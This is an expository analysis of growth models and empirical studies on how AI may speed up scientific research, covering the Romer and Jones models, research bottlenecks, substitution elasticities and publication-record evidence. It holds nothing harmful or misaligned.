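In Romer's 1990 model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is c × S, and a larger research effort raises it permanently. Romer considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities would eventually run out. In 1995, Charles Jones pointed out that the number of American researchers had risen greatly without raising the growth rate, and proposed a model in which β is greater than 0.

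Steady growth is still possible in Jones's model, but only on one condition. For the growth rate to stay constant, S^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, so S^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. A quantity raised to a power grows at its own rate multiplied by that power, which means that λ times the growth of S equals β times the growth of A. Rearranged:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

The equation no longer includes the size of the research effort. In Romer's model a large research sector is enough for fast growth, but in Jones's the sector has to keep growing. With β at 3 and technology growing 1.3% a year, growth would halve in 25 years if the number of researchers stopped rising, and halve again over the next 50.

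### Measured values of β

Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 and estimated β by comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in technology. They found a β above 3 for the American economy. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, repeated the calculation with two other measures of researchers' wages and got 2.5 and 2.6. Three is a reasonable round number for the whole economy, but individual technologies differ greatly.

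The β values below come from the appendix, except for the round figure of 3. They are based on the assumption that researchers' wages rose one percentage point a year faster than recorded, which allows for the possibility that the average graduate has become less able. The other columns follow from the equation with λ equal to 1.

| Technology | β | Growth if research input grows 4% a year | Eventual effect of ten times the research input |
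|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 20% | × 100,000 |
| Agricultural TFP, American research only | 1.6 | 2.5% | × 4.2 |
| American economy | 2.5 | 1.6% | × 2.5 |
| Agricultural TFP, worldwide research | 2.7 | 1.5% | × 2.3 |
| American economy, round figure | 3 | 1.3% | × 2.15 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 6.4 | 0.6% | × 1.4 |

The last column relies on the fact that, in the long run, A is proportional to S^(λ/β). With β equal to 3, ten times the research input gives technology 10^(1/3) = 2.15 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That is a level shift. (The figure for chips shows what the equation implies, not what physics allows.)

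Growth takes a long time to return to its old rate, though. Suppose AI multiplies research input by ten overnight, after which the input goes back to growing 4% a year:

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology, % a year | Technology relative to no jump |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0 | 13.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.06 |

Average growth over the first decade would be nearly 6% a year, so this level shift would at first look like a growth-rate shift.

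A growth-rate shift requires research input to grow permanently faster. If AI systems did the research and their number grew 25% a year, technology would eventually grow about 8% a year. But total research input has to grow that fast, not just the part that AI supplies. If AI does 1% of all research today and its contribution grows 25% a year while the human contribution grows 4%, AI will take about 25 years to match the human researchers. Until then, total input will grow much more slowly than 25% a year.

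The historical record determines the ratio λ/β better than it determines either exponent. If duplication among researchers lowers λ to 0.5, a β of 1.5 fits roughly the same history. The steady growth rate and the eventual effect of a tenfold jump in research effort stay the same, since both depend only on the ratio. But the jump would take longer to have its effect, because growth would at first rise by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10.

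β also bears on the earlier argument about percentages and absolute gains. When β is below 1, each researcher makes larger absolute improvements as technology advances, even though the percentages shrink. When it is above 1, the absolute improvements shrink too. At a β of 3, each researcher's absolute contribution falls by three-quarters every time technology doubles.

### When better technology creates more research

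Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AI researchers might grow as technology improves. Better chips and more efficient software let the same budget run more AI systems, which can then improve the chips and software further. The simplest model of this loop makes S proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

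Here are three technologies that each start out growing 4% a year, with λ equal to 1:

| Year | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 25 | 8% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 20% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 45 | 40% | 4% | 0.9% |

With β at 0.5, the growth rate would become infinite in year 50.

The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In this equation r equals λ/β, so the loop accelerates only if r is greater than 1. For the American economy r is between about 0.3 and 0.4, and for transistors per chip it is about 5. (Researchers estimate r for AI software separately, from records of AI development.)

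A high r isn't enough by itself to make growth accelerate. Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips, yet the number of transistors grew at a steady 35% a year for four decades. Research input grew only about 7% a year because it consisted largely of engineers and equipment, which did not multiply along with the transistors. For growth to accelerate, research input has to keep up with the technology, so AI must do most of the work that people and laboratories now do.

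Aghion, Jones and Jones prove in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the same condition applies when machines do all the research and the economy builds more of them out of its savings. They distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Fully automated research leads to the second kind if β is below 1, but to neither kind at the value of β for the American economy.

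### The part that AI can't speed up

In the models so far, AI either can do every research task or simply adds to the number of researchers. Suppose instead that AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work on a project and has no effect on the rest. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time, so it finishes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project finishes 9.2 times as fast. However fast AI becomes, the project can't go more than ten times as fast. With β equal to 3, a tenfold increase in effective research input eventually makes technology 2.15 times as advanced. If experiments that AI can't speed up take half of the project's time, as in the earlier example, research can go at most twice as fast, and technology eventually becomes only 1.26 times as advanced.

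This limit applies to a sequence of projects in which each depends on the last. While a laboratory waits for the results of one experiment, it can start others if it has the money and equipment. A fixed delay therefore limits the total number of experiments less than it limits how quickly researchers can learn from one result and act on it. But if the slow part needs something scarce, such as patients for a trial or time on a telescope, running projects in parallel doesn't help.

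The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports Charles Jones's estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP and that automating it infinitely well would raise output by only 50%. The other two-thirds would still take as much effort as before, so output would rise to 1 divided by two-thirds, or 1.5 times its current level.

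Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that economists ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as they already do for labour or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Likewise, more intelligence may add little in research fields that lack other inputs, but more in fields where intelligence is still scarce.

### How well computing can replace researchers

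Aghion and colleagues treat research as many tasks. People do the tasks that haven't been automated, and capital such as computers does the rest. The effect of adding computers depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how plentiful the other is, but if it is above 1, the plentiful input can substitute for the scarce one.

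In the table, people and computing start out equally important, and only the amount of computing increases. The last column assumes β is 3.

| Elasticity | Research input with 100 times the computing | With 10,000 times | Eventual effect of 10,000 times on technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.98 | × 2.00 | × 1.26 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 4.6 |
| 2 | × 30 | × 2,550 | × 14 |

The forecast depends largely on which elasticity an economist assumes. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in computing nearly doubles research input, and the next adds almost nothing. With an elasticity of 2, researchers are no longer essential.

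Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below 1 is the natural case. If it were above 1, accumulating machines would make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. An elasticity of exactly 1 also fits history badly. An older model by the economist Joseph Zeira has that elasticity. In it, growth in income per person equals TFP growth divided by labour's share of income, and each newly automated task reduces labour's share. If TFP grows 1% a year, reducing labour's share from two-thirds to a half raises income growth from 1.5% to 2%. Automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so under this model growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but neither did for most of the twentieth century.

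This is good evidence about the production of goods. Aghion and colleagues assume that research is similar, which may or may not be true when AI systems can write a program, read the results and decide what to try next.

With an elasticity below 1, a single round of automation causes a level shift, unless β is 0, as in Romer's model, where it raises the growth rate permanently. Suppose instead that AI takes over 5% of the remaining research tasks every year. The number of researchers per remaining task then grows by about 5% a year, even if the total number of researchers stays the same. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, this has the same effect as 5% annual growth in research input. If the number of researchers also grows by 4% a year and β is 3, technological growth would rise from 1.3% to 3% a year. Computing for research would have to grow fast enough to keep up with the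 human input, or it would become the scarce input instead.

After fifty years of this, people would do fewer than 8% of the tasks they do now, yet growth would still be steady. The bottleneck would shrink by the same proportion every year without ever disappearing. If the bottleneck stopped shrinking, growth would drift back towards 1.3%.

Aghion and colleagues find something similar for goods when they simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income settles near a third, even though people end up doing almost none of the original tasks. This is because automated goods become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as they have with food. The simulation is the best formal argument that incomes could keep growing at a steady rate even with very capable AI.

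They also show that, if the elasticity is exactly 1, growth can explode without full automation. When A stands for TFP, the condition amounts to this:

share of research tasks automated > β × share of goods tasks still done by people

(The economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct proof.) With a β of 3 and people doing two-thirds of goods tasks, the right-hand side is 2. A share can't exceed 1, so automating all research would not be enough. People's share of goods tasks would also have to fall below a third. With a β as low as the one for transistors, automating 14% of research tasks would be enough. The explosive scenarios therefore require either an economy-wide β much lower than the historical estimate or extensive automation outside research.

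In a more recent model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation makes growth accelerate, but the tasks that people still do hold output back. According to Agrawal and colleagues, output in the model is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. That is 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first two decades and 0.7 in the next two. The extra growth in the first two decades would be almost impossible to detect in economic statistics.

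### Obstacles that remain after full automation

Automating every research task would not remove all limits on growth. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics cap their efficiency. If an economy needs both computation and energy, the one that improves more slowly limits how fast output can grow. Aghion and colleagues see Moore's law as a possible warning, since faster computation did not speed up economic growth.

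Incentives could be another obstacle. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which each invention needs one step that machines can do and one that only people can do. As machines speed up their step, each invention has less time to earn money before the next one replaces it. In the extreme case, an invention earns nothing, firms stop paying people to do the human step, and growth tapers off.

Daron Acemoglu and colleagues have modelled a similar danger for knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues explain that people in this model put less effort into learning when AI gives them accurate advice. Because their learning adds to the general knowledge everyone draws on, that knowledge then shrinks and may eventually vanish. This is a theoretical possibility that requires very accurate AI and people who readily give up learning. It is the first feedback in these models that makes AI reduce knowledge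 instead of increasing it.

### AI as a better way to search

Agrawal and colleagues focus more on AI that helps scientists search for new ideas than on AI that replaces scientists. New ideas often combine old ones. Ten ideas can form 1,023 combinations, counting each idea on its own, and twenty can form more than a million. Each additional idea roughly doubles the number. If researchers could examine all these combinations, knowledge would grow explosively with or without AI.

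A research team can't consider every possible combination of existing ideas, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number it can usefully consider grows only in proportion to the number of existing ideas, at about 0.7 combinations per idea. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, chosen partly because it produces an equation like Romer's. Scientists' judgment determines which few combinations the team considers.

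In this model, research has four stages. A team finds a question, finds an idea that might answer it, designs something that puts the idea into practice, and tests the design. In drug discovery, for example, the team may notice that no known molecule binds to a faulty protein, work out what kind of molecule could, choose candidates, and test them in the laboratory. Research productivity is the productivity of each of the four stages multiplied together.

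AI helps most with design. Suppose a team testing molecules at random has a one-in-a-million chance of success with each test. If an AI model trained on earlier successes raises the chance to one in a hundred, the team can expect to need about a hundred tests. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, says that AI suits problems with a vast number of combinations, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a way to simulate it. Designing molecules often meets these conditions, but developing a new theory in physics usually doesn't.

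AI predictions can also be wrong. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to search for materials that would capture carbon dioxide from the air. Agrawal and colleagues recount that critics doubted whether the selected materials could bind the gas well enough. A team member replied that they had been testing methods, not claiming to have definitively identified new materials.

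The model multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so if AI makes design ten times as productive, overall productivity rises tenfold, however slow testing is. Slow testing would limit the gain if the model instead added up the time spent on each stage. But success rates have ceilings. Once a team gets every question, idea and design right, only faster testing can raise productivity further.

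Agrawal and colleagues add another kind of bottleneck in a separate model, where scientists move between tasks as AI changes the skills that each task requires. Output depends on the geometric mean of staffing, so having very few people on one task limits total output. With 50 people on design and 50 on testing, the geometric mean is 50. If AI leads 40 people to move from testing to design, leaving 90 and 10, the mean falls to 30. Some laboratories seem to have done the opposite. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, because someone had to check and interpret the predictions.

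Agrawal and colleagues' hopes for growth depend on the Romer form, in which β is 0. Doubling research productivity once would then permanently raise growth from 2% to 4% a year, a change they would call transformational. If β were 3, the same doubling would eventually raise the level of technology by 26% but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged. The model also doesn't explain the historical decline in research productivity, which they accept as a finding. With a constant number of scientists, AI would have to double research productivity every 13 years just to offset that decline.

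### Data and assumptions

Only some of the quantities in these models come from measurement:

| Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|
| Past growth of research input | Measured from research spending and wages |
| λ/β for technologies that people have improved | Estimated from history, with very different results for different technologies |
| λ and β separately | Estimates of β assume that λ is 1 |
| Value of β when AI does the research | Assumed to equal the human value, or varied as a thought experiment |
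| Elasticity between researchers and computing | Assumed to be below 1, by analogy with goods production |
| Share of research that AI can't speed up | Assumed; the tenth and the half used above are illustrations |

The assumed quantities matter most for AI, and Benjamin Jones has proposed ways to estimate some of them. In his 2025 model of research and development, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how much better machines are at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If that limit is severe, even superintelligent machines make little difference.

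### Noah Smith's golden age

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, which has been slowing science, because anyone who can build chips and data centres can create more. These AI researchers, he says, don't need decades of education and can read the entire literature. He expects an extraordinary few decades for science, though he allows that diminishing returns may set in later.

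The limit on the number of researchers is the strongest part of his case. Price had already argued that the number of scientists can't outgrow the population forever, and Smith notes that low birth rates were making the shortage worse. In Jones's model, AI could keep growth from fading just by keeping the number of researchers rising. Whether AI also raises growth above its old rate depends on how fast the number of AIs doing research grows after the initial build-up.

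AI would also escape the dilution of talent, which Ekerdt and Wu, as quoted by Smith, estimate has lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%. Reversing it completely would multiply research productivity by 1.6 to 2.1, making up for only 9 to 14 years of the decline in American research productivity. At a β of 3, the reversal would eventually make technology 17% to 29% more advanced than it would otherwise be.

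Faster training could have a bigger effect by lowering β. A system that absorbs the literature in days escapes the burden of knowledge, but if researchers have already found the easiest discoveries, AI faces the same shortage. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond". Smith thinks AI may also make new kinds of discovery possible, which would be like adding a new pond. Suppose β is 3 and research input grows 4% a year. If the burden of knowledge accounts for half of β, removing it would double steady growth from 1.3% to 2.7% a year. For growth to accelerate, the burden would have to account for more than two-thirds of β. The estimates of β don't separate the burden of knowledge from the shortage of easy discoveries.

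He also describes an economic loop in which scientific advances raise GDP and a richer society pays for more AI scientists. Human research doesn't have this loop, because researchers' wages rise along with everyone else's income. A country that always spends 3% of its income on research gets no more researchers when income per person doubles. The price of computing isn't tied to wages in the same way, so with AI the same 3% could pay for twice as much research.

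The equation can be used to calculate how much this would add. Suppose AI does all the research, and research input grows in proportion to technology plus another 4% a year from other sources, such as cheaper chips. If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology grows at a steady rate of 4% divided by β − 1, or 2% a year, compared with 1.3% without the feedback from technology to research input. If the other sources add 25% a year, technology grows 12.5% a year instead of 8.3%. The feedback makes growth 50% faster in both cases, but the rate stays constant. It would keep accelerating only if β were below 1.

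All of this assumes that people are no longer essential to research. Smith concedes that some task, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking, may still need them, possibly for a long time, although he would bet against it. He adds that scientists would still have far more capital to work with. But if the elasticity of substitution between people and computing is below 1, extra capital has a limited effect, such as the doubling of research input in the earlier table. Research growth would then depend again on the number of people, or on how quickly AI takes over their remaining tasks.

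Experiments could be a bottleneck even if no human task is. Smith writes that AI will almost eliminate the time needed for theory, but also that theory is usually the short part of the research cycle. Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the structure of DNA once the necessary data were available. If theory and reading take no time, speeding up research further requires quicker experiments, or AI that can tell which experiments are not worth doing.

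## Publication records and surveys of scientists who use AI

Growth models require a figure for how much AI speeds up research. Comparing scientists who use AI with scientists who don't can give a misleading figure, because scientists choose whether to use it, and those who do may have been more productive anyway. An experiment that gave AI to randomly chosen scientists would avoid this problem.

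For about six months, economists thought they had a randomized study of how AI affects scientists' work. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He wrote that a large American company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. The scientists got it in randomly chosen groups at different times, so he could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The tool supposedly led them to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents, and raised product innovation by 17%. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised the paper.

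In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT did not publicly explain what was wrong, citing student privacy.

The paper had been the best-known evidence that AI leads to more discoveries and products in a working laboratory, as opposed to more papers. It also seemed to show that the best scientists gain most from AI because they can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. That may still be true, but the paper is no longer a reason to believe it. The remaining large studies rely on paper counts or scientists' reports of how much time they save, and none assigned AI at random.

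### Three times as many papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who had used AI in their research published about three times as many papers a year as those who hadn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and the University of Chicago's figures on earlier leadership and narrower topics come from it.

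Hao and colleagues trained a small language model to identify AI papers from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. They compared its choices with experts' labels for 1,320 papers, and its F1 score was 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of AI papers it found. A purely random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten AI papers. Either the sample included extra AI papers, and the model may be less accurate on the whole literature, or the score depends on very few cases.

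"AI" has a broad meaning here. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901 that condenses many variables into a few. A chemist who uses ChatGPT for every paper but never mentions it in a title or abstract counts as a non-user.

Much of the threefold gap could arise even if AI had no effect. A scientist counts as an adopter after one AI paper, so scientists who write more papers are more likely to become adopters. Suppose half of all scientists publish 3 papers in a career and the other half publish 30, and each paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI. Adopters would average 27 papers and everyone else 15, a ratio of 1.8.

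Hao and colleagues made several further comparisons that deal with part of this problem:

| Scientists compared | Adopters' papers a year, relative to others | Adopters' citations a year, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.02 | 4.84 |
| Published every year for at least five years | 2.40 | 3.88 |
| Published every year for at least ten years | 2.41 | 4.31 |
| Similar records in their first three years, compared in year ten | 1.10 | 1.24 |

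The last row compares 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. The two groups' output differs by about 10%, compared with about 200% for all scientists, which suggests that most of the 200% gap is due to selection. Selection may also account for part of the 10%, since two people with equal records after three years can differ in ambition, funding or field. Hao and colleagues say that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

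The 10% could also be too low. It comes from comparing people who published an AI paper in year three with people who never published one, and some of the first group may hardly have used AI again.

It also does not cover language models. The data end in 2025, so anyone in this group who had reached the tenth year of a career had started by 2016 and used AI by 2018. Hao and colleagues repeated their other main analyses on the 4.8 million papers published since the start of 2023 and got consistent results, though they describe these as a starting point. Those results still concern papers that present AI as a research method. In a 2026 survey described below, 93% of scientists used AI tools at least sometimes, so the "non-AI" papers of recent years must include many whose authors had help from a language model.

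Papers that used AI had 19% fewer authors on average. They had 31% fewer junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project, but only 11% fewer established ones. If AI is replacing the work of junior scientists, research gets cheaper now but trains fewer people for later. The teams could equally be smaller because computational projects have always needed fewer people than laboratory ones.

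Scientists' adoption of AI looks more like a continuation of long-run growth than a break from it. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports that scientists' use of AI models has grown nearly exponentially for well over a decade. Hao and colleagues find that between 1980 and 2025 the share of papers using AI rose 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology, or about 5% and 9% a year. They also find that growth sped up with each generation of methods.

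### The range of topics

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used a second language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and measured how far the most distant paper in each group lay from the group's centre. They repeated this a thousand times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers.

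In Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a neuroscientist takes the 4.63% figure to mean that the range of topics being studied is shrinking by nearly 5%. But Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Adding AI papers to a literature doesn't remove any topics from it, so science as a whole would become narrower only if scientists who took up AI abandoned subjects that nobody else then studied. Hao and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. Part of the 4.63% may also come from vocabulary, since a language model will represent abstracts that all describe neural networks as similar even when their subjects differ.

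Their explanation for the narrowing is still plausible. Machine learning needs data, so scientists use it where data are plentiful. Across topics, the correlation between AI use and how often papers mention data rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's earlier citations and its priority for funders had almost no relation to AI use. If AI papers help scientists' careers, ambitious scientists have a reason to leave questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

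Hao and colleagues' other collective finding is that papers citing the same earlier work are less likely to cite each other when that work is an AI paper. About 9% of pairs that shared a source also cited each other in their sample, but the rate was 22% lower when the source was an AI paper, which would make it about 7%. They call this result "lonely crowds" and think it leads to duplicated work. But they also found that papers citing an AI paper are spread over a slightly wider range of subjects than those citing other papers, and a geologist and a cancer researcher who borrow the same method have little reason to cite each other.

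AI papers also have lower disruption scores. Given what is now known about the CD index, these scores are weak evidence until someone checks whether AI papers simply have longer reference lists.

### More manuscripts after ChatGPT

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues searched about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 for signs that a language model had helped to write them.

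They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They used these frequencies to estimate what share of the sentences in a new abstract a language model had written or altered. If the estimate was above 10%, they classified the paper as AI-assisted, and they dated each author's adoption to the month of the first such paper. They then compared the author's output before and after that month with the output of authors who had no AI-assisted papers. They excluded the month of adoption from this comparison because an adopter has by definition posted a paper that month.

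| Repository | Rise in output after adoption | Average papers per author in 2022 | Extra papers a year, from a simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, without core AI fields | 36.2% | 2.38 | 0.83 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 52.9% | 1.65 | 0.66 |
| SSRN (mainly social sciences and law) | 59.8% | 1.83 | 0.55 |

The last column implies gains of roughly 30% to 40% in all three repositories, so the estimate of almost 60% for SSRN depends a good deal on the statistical model.

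Comparing authors with their own earlier output is much better than comparing adopters with everyone else, but it doesn't remove selection bias, because an author who posts nothing after 2022 can't be counted as an adopter. Imagine 100 scientists who each post two papers a year until the end of 2022, when 25 of them leave research. Another 25 start using a language model, which has no effect on their output. The adopters still post two papers a year, while the other 75 now average 1.33, so adoption appears to have raised output by 50%.

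Nobody knows how large this bias is in the real data. It should also make adopters look unusually productive shortly before their first AI-assisted paper. Kusumegi and colleagues see signs of this early rise when they use stricter detection, and they attribute it to AI use that the stricter method missed. The bias could also explain the rise, because an author in the middle of a productive spell is more likely to post a paper that the detector classifies as AI-assisted.

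The differences in gains between groups of authors are better evidence of a real effect. On bioRxiv, output rose 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Language models save more time for people who write in a second language, so we would expect this pattern if the models caused the increase. The gains also remained when Kusumegi and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the adjustment that changed the result in Brand's study.

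A gain of 36% is a one-time increase equal to about three years of arXiv's earlier growth. It can't fully account for the recent surge, because by September 2026 monthly submissions to arXiv were 62% above what the old 10% growth rate would have produced. The fast-growing AI fields that Kusumegi and colleagues excluded must explain some of the difference. Newer tools may also explain some of it, since the study's data end before models could reason at length or carry out a literature search.

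### Polished writing and wider reading

More manuscripts do not necessarily mean more research worth publishing. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by scoring the complexity of each preprint's abstract, based on sentence and word length, and checking whether the preprint had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal in 28,000 referee reports on submissions to ICLR 2024, and when they counted promotional words instead of measuring complexity.

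They conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. The evidence is consistent with that, but it concerns differences among AI-assisted papers, so it doesn't establish that the average AI-assisted paper is worse than the average paper without AI. Complexity may partly reflect how much of the abstract the model wrote, and authors who leave more of the writing to the model may also put less effort into the research.

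Either way, editors can no longer treat clear, sophisticated prose as a rough sign that authors have taken care. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will rely more on the reputation of authors and their universities, which would hurt the non-native English speakers whom language models have helped.

Kusumegi and colleagues' results on reading are more encouraging. After adoption, authors cited works that were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations, and they were 12% more likely to cite books. The researchers also studied the February 2023 launch of Bing Chat, a search engine with a built-in language model. Compared with people who reached arXiv through Google, Bing users began to open more books, and papers that were about two months newer.

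These changes are small, but they are evidence against the fear that AI will send everyone to the same famous papers. They also suggest that the narrowing Hao and colleagues describe may not occur with language models, which can help with topics that lack large data sets. But a wider range of references does not necessarily mean a wider range of research topics, because a scientist can read more widely while working on the same problem as everyone else.

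### Seven hours a week

Publication records don't show what scientists do with the time AI saves. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, and inventoried specialised AI models for science. According to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, the survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and the inventory listed 2,690 models.

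The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 45 hours could therefore do the same work in 38, or 18% more work in the same time. But Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the scientists hadn't already subtracted checking time from the seven hours, spending a quarter of those hours on it would reduce the gain to 13%.

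A one-time gain of 13% to 18% would make up for two to three years of the decline in American research productivity, if the extra hours are as productive as the old ones.

Other steps may be holding research up. About 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The models with bottlenecks predict this pattern. But this is a single survey, with no record of how scientists would have answered before language models, and a growing backlog may be normal in a healthy laboratory. It can even help, if scientists have a good way to choose which ideas to test first.

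The survey probably overestimates how much scientists use AI. Codreanu and colleagues recruited respondents through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and nearly half of the respondents used AI every day. Of the 18 authors, 15 work for Google or Google DeepMind, including all three who led the study, and the other three include researchers at MIT FutureTech. Google has an interest in a large estimate of time saved. The finding about bottlenecks is less favorable to AI, but it also suits a company that sells AI, because it implies that the tools work and that something else causes the delays.

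Other sources also put the delay in the laboratory. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance. In it, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reports, 21% in research analysis, and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. (The answers add up to less than 100%, so respondents probably chose one area each, and the other 99% may still have seen some value in the wet lab.) James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

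*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) compares the two main sets of records of what scientists ask AI to do, and the two differ. Data analysis and modelling made up 42% of the Gemini interactions, and research communication 14%. In ChatGPT, reading and learning accounted for more than 35% of scientists' requests, and writing for more than 30%. Some of the difference must come from the use of different categories, and from scientists doing much of their coding in Codex, OpenAI's separate programming tool.

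Developing ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 7% of the ChatGPT requests, though a few such requests could still matter a lot. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they had a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or refinement. In the accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. However, all of these scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and OpenAI employs or pays all three authors.

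### Production and progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known pessimistic reading of such figures in a 2025 essay. They argue that science already has a large gap between production (papers) and progress (discoveries that change what people know or can do). If something other than the production of papers limits progress, they say, producing papers faster won't help, just as adding lanes to a highway doesn't help when the delay is at a tollbooth. They think AI could even slow science down by burying good work under more papers and by letting researchers improve predictions from a flawed theory instead of replacing it.

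In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found an error called *data leakage* in 294 papers across 17 fields. Leakage occurs when a model gets information during training that it shouldn't have until the test, like a student who sees the exam questions in advance. Several papers on predicting civil wars had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than older statistical methods. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared.

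Their argument has lost one piece of evidence, because most of the fall in the CD index did not hold up in the 2026 dispute in *Nature*. Bloom and colleagues' results on research productivity and Chu and Evans's results on large fields are still evidence of a gap that existed before language models, but they do not show whether AI widens it.

A neuroscientist's essay in Persuasion combines the results of Hao and colleagues with those of Kusumegi and colleagues and concludes that AI brings more papers but fewer breakthroughs. Neither team counted breakthroughs, so the claim about them goes beyond the data. The essay is more convincing on incentives. Only about 10% of grant applications succeed, and in a Pew survey 69% of American scientists said that projects expected to yield quick results have too much influence on the direction of research. Scientists under such pressure will naturally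 use a time-saving tool to write more papers.

But some of the extra production is surely progress. If a good biologist who finds it hard to write in English can now publish results without months of delay, other scientists learn of them sooner. Smith objects more broadly that AI agents could work on many research questions in parallel, which would add researchers as well as papers. He concedes that it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise TFP growth.

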